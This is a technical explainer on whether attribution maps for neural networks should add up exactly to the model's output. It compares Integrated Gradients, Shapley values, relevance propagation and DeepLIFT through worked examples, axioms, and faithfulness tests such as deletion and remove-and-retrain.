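# Completeness in Input Attribution: Does an Exact Decomposition of a Neural Network's Output Explain It Better?

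## Input attribution and the requirement that scores add up

Input attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Each method takes a model and one input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, and gives each part of the input a score, called its attribution, for its share in the output. The parts may be pixels or patches of an image, tokens of a text (words or pieces of words), or features in a table, such as an applicant's income. Together, the scores for one input form an attribution map. For images, this is also called a saliency map and is usually shown as a coloured overlay on the picture.

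An attribution map is complete when its scores add up exactly to the model's output, or to the difference between that output and the output for a reference input. Several widely used methods have this property by construction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, calls the equation for this property the closest thing the field has to a universal target. Researchers disagree about whether an exact total makes an explanation better.

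### Outputs, layers and gradients

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), which for a colour photograph are three brightness values per pixel, and passes them through a series of layers made up of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a constant called the bias term, which does not depend on the input. Most units then apply a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

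An image classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a language model computes one for each token that could come next. These scores, called logits, are then converted into probabilities. Attribution methods usually take f(x), the quantity to explain, to be the logit of one class or token rather than its probability. When a network is nearly certain of its answer, the probability barely responds to changes in the input, so its gradients are too small to be of much use to methods that rely on them. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) uses the logit in an example where the classifier VGG-16 gives a photograph of a gazelle a "gazelle" logit of 23.7. A complete attribution method must divide up those 23.7 units.

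The gradient is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input. Each derivative measures how fast the logit rises or falls as one pixel value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software can compute them all in one backward pass through the network, so they take little compute even for large images. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input gives Input × Gradient, the simplest attribution method whose scores might add up to the output.

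People use the resulting maps to find out which parts of an input drove a decision. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes how attributions identify the characteristics that counted most against a rejected applicant. Grabska-Barwińska gives a visual example with a linear classifier of handwritten digits. In an image of a 3, nearly all of the digit's pixels have positive scores for the class "3", while in an image of a 6, most of the digit's pixels have negative scores for the class "1", which means they are evidence against that class.

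### The definition and its other names

Write φᵢ for the attribution of input i. Completeness comes in two forms, and *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) sets them side by side. For a method that uses no reference input, the requirement is

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x).

For a method that compares x with a reference input x′, known as the baseline, it is

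φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

The baseline stands for an absent or neutral input, such as a black image, a blurred copy of the photograph, or the average of the training data. Some authors use a distribution of inputs instead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) does this, subtracting the model's average output over the distribution instead of f(x′).

Grabska-Barwińska points out that completeness without a baseline is a stronger requirement than completeness with one. If a method's scores sum to f(x) for every input x, then subtracting the scores for any baseline x′ from the scores for x gives new scores that sum to f(x) − f(x′), as the baseline form requires. The reverse does not hold, because when f is a nonzero constant, scores of zero satisfy the baseline form but do not sum to f(x).

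The same requirement has several names, depending on where a method came from. In cooperative game theory it is called "efficiency". A rule for dividing a joint gain among players is efficient if it hands out the whole gain, and Shapley values are the best-known such rule. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced the SHAP family of methods in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call it "local accuracy" and write it as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d, where φ₀ is a base value, the model's expected output when no feature is known. Subtracting φ₀ from both sides gives the baseline form again. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use the name "summation-to-delta" for their method DeepLIFT, where delta is the difference from the reference output. Relevance propagation, which passes scores backward from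 the output, imposes a stricter condition called conservation. The scores must add up to the same total at every layer, which implies completeness at the input.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, define completeness more loosely than the usual additive definition. They call a map complete if some fixed function, which need not be addition, recovers f(x) from the map and the input together. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient (3, 1) meets this definition because multiplying it by the inputs and summing gives the output, even though its own entries sum to 4 whatever the input.

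The completeness error is the absolute difference between the sum of the scores and the total they should add up to. An error above zero does not necessarily mean that a method's theory is flawed. Some methods are exact only as integrals, which a computer has to approximate in a finite number of steps. Finer steps reduce the resulting error, which *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) reports as an average over many inputs.

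In related research, "complete" also has meanings unrelated to whether scores add up. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, distinguish attribution completeness from model completeness, which holds when a set of human-understandable concepts retains enough information to recover the model's outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies a similar test to circuits, which are small subsets of a network's components, by replacing everything outside the circuit with baseline values. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) uses the word for coverage, measured by how accurate the scores are on the pixels that influenced the output, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses it for a ranking of features without ties.

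### A linear model and its leftover constant

A model small enough to check by hand shows where the difficulty lies. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2,

and take the input x = (2, 1). The output is 6 + 1 + 2 = 9. The gradient is (3, 1), so Input × Gradient gives x₁ a score of 6 and x₂ a score of 1. Both numbers are exactly what the inputs contribute to the calculation, yet they sum to 7. The remaining 2 is the bias term, and it would be there if both inputs were zero.

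Adding the 2 to either score, or splitting it evenly between them, would bring the total to 9 and give (8, 1), (6, 3) or (7, 2), but nothing in the model favours any of these. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that no method can satisfy completeness without a baseline for every model if it must also give zero to any input that has no effect on the output. For the constant function f = 2, no input has any effect, so every score must be zero, but completeness without a baseline requires the scores to sum to 2.

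A baseline removes the contradiction. For a baseline x′ the difference in outputs is

f(x) − f(x′) = 3(x₁ − x₁′) + (x₂ − x₂′),

and the 2 has cancelled. Each remaining term contains one input only, so the scores suggest themselves: the weight times the change in that input. Shrikumar and colleagues start from the same cancellation in their rule for linear layers. The table gives the results at x = (2, 1).

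| Baseline | Output at baseline | Total to divide | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Completeness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 5 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0 |

The scores add up exactly with any baseline. But the score of x₂ changes from 1 to 0 to −2 while the model and the input stay the same, because each row divides up the difference between the output, 9, and a different baseline output (2, 6 or 5). Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against before they choose a reference, and in some cases to compare several references.

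The other solution is to give the constant its own entry. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, the weights and the bias, whereas an attribution map has room for only D numbers. Leaving out the bias seems harmless for a single linear formula, since anyone can write "plus 2" underneath the map. It matters more in a deep network, where every layer has bias terms and their effect on the output depends on the input.

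Input × Gradient scores can fail to add up to the output even for a single ReLU unit with a bias of −10, an example from Shrikumar and colleagues. The unit outputs x − 10 when x exceeds 10, and zero otherwise. At x = 12 the output is 2 and the gradient is 1, so Input × Gradient assigns 12 to the input and leaves −10 for the bias. At x = 9 the unit is off, and both contributions are zero. The bias's contribution therefore depends on x, so subtracting a fixed constant can't correct the scores. A baseline of zero doesn't correct them either, because the output there is 0 and a complete method would assign 2 to the input at x = 12, while Input × Gradient still assigns 12. Methods that are complete for nonlinear networks need more than the gradient at x. Integrated Gradients, for instance, averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input.

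### Why an exact total is attractive

The simplest argument for completeness is that it leaves nothing unexplained. If the scores for the linear model sum to 7 and the output is 9, a reader who sees only the map cannot tell whether the other 2 came from a constant, a numerical error or an input the method missed. A complete map has no such remainder, because its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline.

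Completeness also puts the scores in units of the output. A gradient of 3 is a rate, 3 units of output per unit of input, so the gradients for income and age cannot be compared without knowing the scales of both inputs. An attribution of 6 out of a difference of 7 is an amount of output. The sum of the attributions then carries the sign and size of the prediction, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) puts it, and each score can be read as one input's contribution to that sum. This suits credit scoring, where analysts already use scorecards that award points for each characteristic.

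Attribution scores are in the units of the quantity that the method divided among the features, and these units are easy to get wrong. DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, the documentation of a commercial modelling platform, warns that some SHAP tools give attributions in units of the final prediction and others in units of the raw score before conversion. With raw-score units, the user must add everything up before converting the total. For example, a feature in a yes-or-no classifier might have an attribution of 1 on the logit scale. If that feature lifts the logit from 0 to 1, the probability rises from 50% to 73%. If it lifts the logit from 3 to 4, the probability rises only from 95% to 98%. The attributions add up in logits, so a user who reads them as percentage points will be wrong.

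Not every attribution method is meant to divide the output among the inputs. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that completeness is a reasonable requirement for scores meant as additive contributions, but not for plain gradients, which measure sensitivity. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of language models, only compares scores with each other. Adding the same constant to all of them therefore changes nothing that the method computes, and their sum has no meaning. Such scores may be enough to show which parts matter most, but they can't show how much of the output each part accounts for.

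### Two claims to test

Judging whether completeness makes an explanation better requires a standard other than completeness. The usual one is faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines as a relation between the explanation of a particular output and the model behaviour it is meant to represent. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, for example by removing the pixels with the highest or lowest scores and measuring how the output changes. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, so a claim that one explanation is better needs to specify the test used.

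The current dispute over completeness comes from work on image classifiers. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that the input gradients, together with each bias term multiplied by its gradient, recover a ReLU network's output exactly. They call this decomposition full gradients. To turn it into an image, they took absolute values, rescaled the components from each layer and added them up. The resulting FullGrad map did better than competing methods in their tests, but it is not complete, because the rescaled scores no longer add up to the output. Its success could come partly from the exact decomposition it started from, or from its use of many layers at once. Grabska-Barwińska, who directly asked "Does completeness matter?", attributed the success to the use of many layers.

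That leaves the claims that an exact total makes an explanation better and that combining evidence from several layers of the network matters more than getting the total right. These need separate tests because a method can produce an exact total without combining layers, and vice versa.

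## How methods make scores add up, and why they still disagree

Input × Gradient scores don't add up for most networks because the method uses the slope of the output at a single point. In the earlier example, ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, that slope is 1, but the output is flat from x = 0 to x = 10. Integrated Gradients instead averages the slope along the whole path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method doesn't use slopes, and switches inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT split up the output layer by layer, working back to the input. A network can also be built so that Input × Gradient is complete.

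### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this method. For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, the photograph gradually brightens from black. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the factor in front of it is how much input i changes from the baseline.

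The proof that the scores add up needs only the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line. Its derivative is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions, and integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). The two are still equal for a ReLU network, despite its kinks, if the line crosses the kinks only at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives an example where this condition fails. For the function max(x₁, x₂), the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the kink, so the partial derivatives do not exist there and the attributions are undefined.

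For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 0 for the first five-sixths of the path and 1 for the rest. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x a score of 12 × 1/6 = 2, which is the whole output. The method also works under saturation, where the output levels off before x reaches its input value. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so Input × Gradient gives x a score of 0 despite the earlier rise, while Integrated Gradients gives it 2 × 1/2 = 1.

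Each point in the numerical approximation of the integral requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the approximation within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to check the arithmetic through the completeness error, by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in outputs and adding points if the two do not match.

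### Shapley values

To apply Shapley values to a model, one first has to define v(S), the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The simplest definition keeps every absent input at its baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the result Baseline Shapley. Start at the baseline, put the inputs in a random order, and switch them one by one to their actual values, recording how much the output changes at each switch. The Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders:

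φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The weight in front of the bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Proving completeness requires no calculus. Within one order, each switch starts from the output the previous switch produced, so the intermediate outputs cancel and the changes sum to f(x) − f(x′). This holds for every order, so it also holds when the changes are averaged over orders. The argument also works for models without useful gradients, such as decision trees.

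Shapley values take much more computation than Integrated Gradients. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and going through them in a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the model, so practitioners often sample a limited number of orders. The scores from each sampled order sum exactly to the right total. An estimate from three orders therefore has a completeness error of zero, even if its individual scores are far from the true Shapley values. This means that measuring completeness error can't detect a poor Shapley estimate, although it can detect a poor approximation of Integrated Gradients.

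Switching pixels one at a time also produces images that are part photograph and part black, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the model's behaviour on such images could distort the scores. Integrated Gradients instead follows a straight path through dimmed versions of the whole photograph.

### Passing the output back through the layers

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output unit a relevance of f(x). Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i has output aᵢ and connects to unit k with weight wᵢₖ, its share of the relevance Rₖ is

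Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ.

Suppose a unit has relevance 6 and receives contributions of 4 and −1, which sum to 3. The contributing units' shares of that relevance are 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1/3) = −2, which sum to 6. A unit that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from them. Because the fractions at each unit sum to 1, the total relevance is conserved.

The formula needs no baseline, but it does need a way to handle bias terms. For the linear model 3x₁ + x₂ + 2 at (2, 1), the formula as written divides the output of 9 in the ratio 6 to 1, giving about 7.7 and 1.3. This distributes the constant in proportion to the inputs' contributions. Bach and colleagues also give a rule for linear models that splits the constant evenly, giving 7 and 2. Both results are complete because they sum to 9.

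Some versions include the bias term in the denominator, so that part of the relevance stays with the bias. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that one such version, which also adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, is equivalent to Input × Gradient in ReLU networks. An active ReLU unit's output equals the denominator, so relevance divided by output passes back through the weights just as a derivative does. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, this version gives 2 × 12/(12 − 10) = 12, the same as Input × Gradient. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also finds the two methods equivalent, by comparing how they divide up the joint effects of several inputs.

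Bach and colleagues stated that conservation alone neither determines a unique set of scores nor guarantees a meaningful one. Their counterexample is a rule for linear classifiers that divides the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. The scores add up exactly to the output, but they all have the same sign as the output, so evidence against a class can appear as evidence for it.

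DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) passes back differences from a baseline instead of the output. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records how much each unit's value changes. It then gives each connection a multiplier, the contribution to the change in output per unit of change in input. For a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights. For a ReLU, the standard "Rescale" rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do in the chain rule, and at every layer the changes times their multipliers sum to the change in the final output. For ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 12, the multiplier is 2/12 and the score is 12 × 2/12 = 2. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

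Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a quick approximation to Integrated Gradients, because it uses the average slope of each nonlinear unit separately instead of the average slope of the whole network. The two methods gave similar scores in most of their tests, especially on simple models. However, DeepLIFT loses completeness when a network multiplies two activations, as gated recurrent networks do. Their example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the output is 1. DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2, while Integrated Gradients gives 3/4 and 1/4. Attention layers in transformers also multiply activations, and propagating scores through them requires special rules.

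Backward methods can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed this pair:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the upper network and (2, −1) for the lower one. Both pairs sum to 1. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, because it depends only on the function, not on how the network computes it. Shapley values of the whole model share this property, but Shapley values applied layer by layer to save time do not. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi show that a network that multiplies x₁ and x₂ first gets layer-by-layer scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The Shapley values of the whole function are 1/3 each.

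This counts against a method when the goal is to learn how the output depends on the input, because identical functions should then get the same scores. But someone studying the network's internal computation might want the scores to reflect that computation.

### Networks without bias terms

Unlike these methods, which adapt the scores to the network, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) adapts the network by removing its bias terms. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along the straight line from zero to the input. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline averages the gradient along this line, so it gives the same scores as Input × Gradient, and they sum to f(x). The result also holds for networks with leaky ReLU units and with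 average or max pooling.

To test whether networks need their bias terms to be accurate, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without them on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. It also gives the average relative difference between Input × Gradient and a numerical approximation of Integrated Gradients.

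| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points and made the two attribution methods nearly identical. One gradient replaced the roughly 128 that Integrated Gradients needed to converge. The reduced computation mattered to Hesse and colleagues because they wanted to use attributions during training to discourage a network from relying on the wrong features.

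These were already older designs in 2021, and the authors advised checking each new architecture before removing its biases. A network without biases must also output zero for an all-zero input, which may not suit every task. The approach does not explain a network that already has bias terms, because it requires training a different network and the explanation applies to that one.

### One function, two exact answers

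The function f = x₁²x₂ is simple enough to work through by hand with several methods. Its output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so a complete method's scores for x₁ and x₂ must add up to 1.

The derivatives are 2x₁x₂ for x₁ and x₁² for x₂. At (1, 1) they equal 2 and 1, which are also the Input × Gradient scores. For Integrated Gradients, the path runs through the points (α, α), where the derivatives are 2α² and α². Their averages for α between 0 and 1 are 2/3 and 1/3. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can switch on. The output stays at 0 until both are on, so the input that switches on second gets the whole 1, and each input averages 1/2.

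The table also includes occlusion, which sets one input at a time to its baseline value and measures how far the output falls. Doing this to either input lowers the output from 1 to 0.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | Completeness error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 2 : 1 |
| Input × Gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 : 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 : 1 |
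| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 : 1 |

The two complete methods, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, disagree about whether x₁ matters more than x₂. Input × Gradient gives three times the Integrated Gradients scores, so their maps would be identical after the usual rescaling for display. Likewise, occlusion gives twice the Shapley values. Sorting the four methods by completeness error would therefore group Integrated Gradients with Shapley values, even though they disagree, and separate each from the method that gives the same proportions.

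The factor of 3 follows from a result proved by Hesse and colleagues. If multiplying the input by any positive number c multiplies the output by cᵏ, where k is at least 1, then Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals Input × Gradient divided by k. Here k is 3, and for a ReLU network without biases it is 1. A network with biases generally has no such k, and the two methods can then differ in the relative sizes of their scores as well as in overall scale. The large differences in the ImageNet table could come from scale, pattern or both, but when Hesse and colleagues rescaled the maps for one image on an ordinary AlexNet, the maps still differed visibly.

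It is hard to say which complete attribution is right. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the one from Integrated Gradients, which divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. In their example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, an even split looks naive. But if the question is what happens when an input is missing, an even split is the natural answer, because removing either input reduces the output to zero, whatever its exponent.

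The methods also disagree about the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂). At (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values give 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Shrikumar and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule credits only the smaller input, while its RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative changes separately, splits the credit equally.

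Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give the same scores for many simple models. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove that the two methods agree on sums of functions of single inputs and on plain products such as x₁x₂. They also fitted ReLU networks to simulated data with five or eight inputs and judged the differences modest. They recommended Baseline Shapley for tabular data, mainly because it also works for tree models. Their simulations provide little evidence about images, which have thousands of inputs.

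### Axioms that narrow the choice

Completeness is a single equation, however many scores there are, so it leaves a great deal open. One way to narrow the choice is to add further requirements, or axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn begin with three common ones besides completeness:

- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets zero.
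- Non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values, no score is negative.

For smooth functions, a method satisfies all four exactly when it averages gradients over one or more monotone paths, on which no input ever moves back towards its baseline. Integrated Gradients uses one such path, the diagonal. Baseline Shapley averages over all paths that change one input at a time. Many other methods qualify. For x₁²x₂, moving x₁ before x₂ gives scores of (0, 1), the opposite order gives (1, 0), and curved paths can give any split in between.

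Integrated Gradients is a limiting case of Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each input's change into many tiny steps and apply Shapley values to the steps. As the steps shrink, the paths traced by the random orders stay closer to the diagonal, and for a smooth function the result approaches Integrated Gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that satisfies symmetry. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values and equal baselines. Later researchers found counterexamples, because a path can follow the diagonal whenever those conditions hold and leave it otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the result by adding affine scale invariance, which means that changing units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the scores. Integrated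 Gradients is the only method using a single monotone path that satisfies both requirements. The result excludes Shapley values only because they use more than one path.

Their other characterisations do rule out Shapley values directly. One requires proportionality, meaning that each score must be proportional to its input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. Another characterisation compares slopes. If one model's output is never more sensitive to input i than another model's output is to input j, then i's score per unit of change must not exceed j's. The last requires the scores for a product of powers to be in proportion to the exponents, as in the x₁²x₂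 example, and extends this to other smooth functions by approximating them with polynomials.

An equally reasonable axiom, demand monotonicity, supports Baseline Shapley over Integrated Gradients. If raising an input never lowers the output, the axiom requires that raising that input never lowers its score. Integrated Gradients violates this for min(x₁, x₂). With x₂ fixed at 3 and a zero baseline, x₁ gets a score of 2.9 when its value is 2.9, but zero when its value is 3.1. Its Baseline Shapley score rises from 1.45 to 1.5. Sundararajan and Najmi use demand monotonicity to single out Baseline Shapley. Their proof carries over a theorem about sharing costs between people. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn criticise this step in Sundararajan and Najmi's parallel result for Integrated Gradients.

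The axioms therefore mostly restate the dispute rather than settle it. Proportionality makes sense when the inputs are dollars invested in a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it is less obvious for pixels. They doubt that any one method is best, and see the extra axioms as a way to identify when Integrated Gradients is preferable.

### Choices the axioms leave open

Sarpong and Commey argue in their 2026 survey that every additive attribution method depends on assumptions. They group these into five choices: how to represent an absent feature, which reference to compare with, which path to follow, which nearby inputs to sample, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. Not every method involves all five. They propose that studies report these choices alongside any attribution map.

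The axioms fix everything about Integrated Gradients except the baseline. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the baselines (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) all have an output of zero, so the scores add up to 1 in each case. But the scores are (2/3, 1/3) for the baseline (0, 0), (1, 0) for (0, 1), and (0, 1) for (1, 0). In the last two cases, one input equals its baseline value and therefore gets a score of zero. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the object in the photograph is black.

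The freedom to choose a baseline and a path can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that someone refused a loan may want to hear only about things they can change. If the baseline has the applicant's age but a different level of education, age gets a score of zero. The path can also be adjusted. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention a variant of Integrated Gradients that gradually sharpens a blurred image instead of brightening a black one.

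For Shapley values, the definition of an absent feature matters just as much. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that they are the only values satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and anonymity (relabelling the features does not change their shares). But the theorem takes v(S) as given, and there are several ways to define it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the two most popular, which both average over data instead of using a single baseline. The marginal version fills in the absent features with values from any example in the data, while the conditional version uses only examples that match the present features.

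The conditional and marginal versions agree when the features are independent, but they can differ sharply when the features are correlated. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model f = y² that ignores its other feature, x. In the data, x is almost always 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in very rare cases both are 5. The output is then 25, against an average of about 2.5, and both versions produce scores that add up to the difference of 22.5. Because x is 5 only when y is 5, the conditional version gives each feature 11.25, while the marginal version gives y the full 22.5 and x nothing. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature needs the marginal version, because the conditional one would wrongly suggest that this model uses x. The conditional version avoids combinations of features that never occur, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026)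 describes it as the standard choice, but the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be estimated.

A poor estimate can make the scores meaningless without changing their sum. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model ignored seven of the ten features. Conditional Shapley values computed directly from the training data still gave those seven nonzero scores. When a tiny amount of noise was added so that no two patients shared a value, any one feature was enough to identify the patient, and the method divided the total equally among all ten features. Treating similar patients as matches reduces the problem, but there is no obvious rule for how similar they should be.

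Even the total can depend on how a method fills in absent features. For f = x₁x₂, suppose the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. If the method draws whole examples as baselines, the average output is 0.5, so the scores at (1, 1) must sum to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it draws x₁ and x₂ separately, the average output is 0.25, so the scores must sum to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

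## How explanations are tested, and which tests depend on the total

Complete methods can give different scores for the same output, so researchers need evidence other than the total to choose between them. They usually get it by changing the input or the network and checking whether the attribution map fits what happens. Most of these tests use only the order of the scores, and some use their relative sizes. Tripling every score would make a complete map incomplete, but it would change the results of very few of these tests.

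### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes pixels from an image, starting with the highest-scored, and records the network's output for the class after each step. Removing a pixel means replacing it, for example with black, an average colour or random values. If the network relies on the highest-scored pixels, the output should fall quickly. Researchers usually reduce the curve of outputs to one number, such as the area under it.

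The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so the output should rise quickly. Another test deletes the lowest-scored pixels first. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal result of that test as a curve that stays flat and drops only near the end.

The known fault of all three is that they create images unlike anything in the training data. The network's output may then fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if no evidence has been lost. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on images damaged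 in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them remained.

Deletion also handles duplicated evidence badly. If an image contains two objects and either is enough to identify the class, deleting either one alone changes nothing, which suggests that neither matters. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?*, point out that equal credit for both might be a better answer.

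### Remove-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to deal with the unnatural images. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with the highest-scored, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. A map is judged better if the new networks lose more accuracy.

They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information. They removed inputs in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 were removed.

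Retraining has its own faults, because the new network is not the one that produced the maps and may rely on different evidence. It can even learn from the shape of the deleted area. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and removed 70% of each image, including the centre, where the object usually is. The retrained network's accuracy reached 88% when they also removed a small area near the edge, in a position that depended on the class, but stayed below 70% when they did not.

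Smooth maps also have an unearned advantage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps without using the network or the image. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that this cannot add information about the network. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. ROAD is a variant designed to stop the shape of the deleted area from revealing the class.

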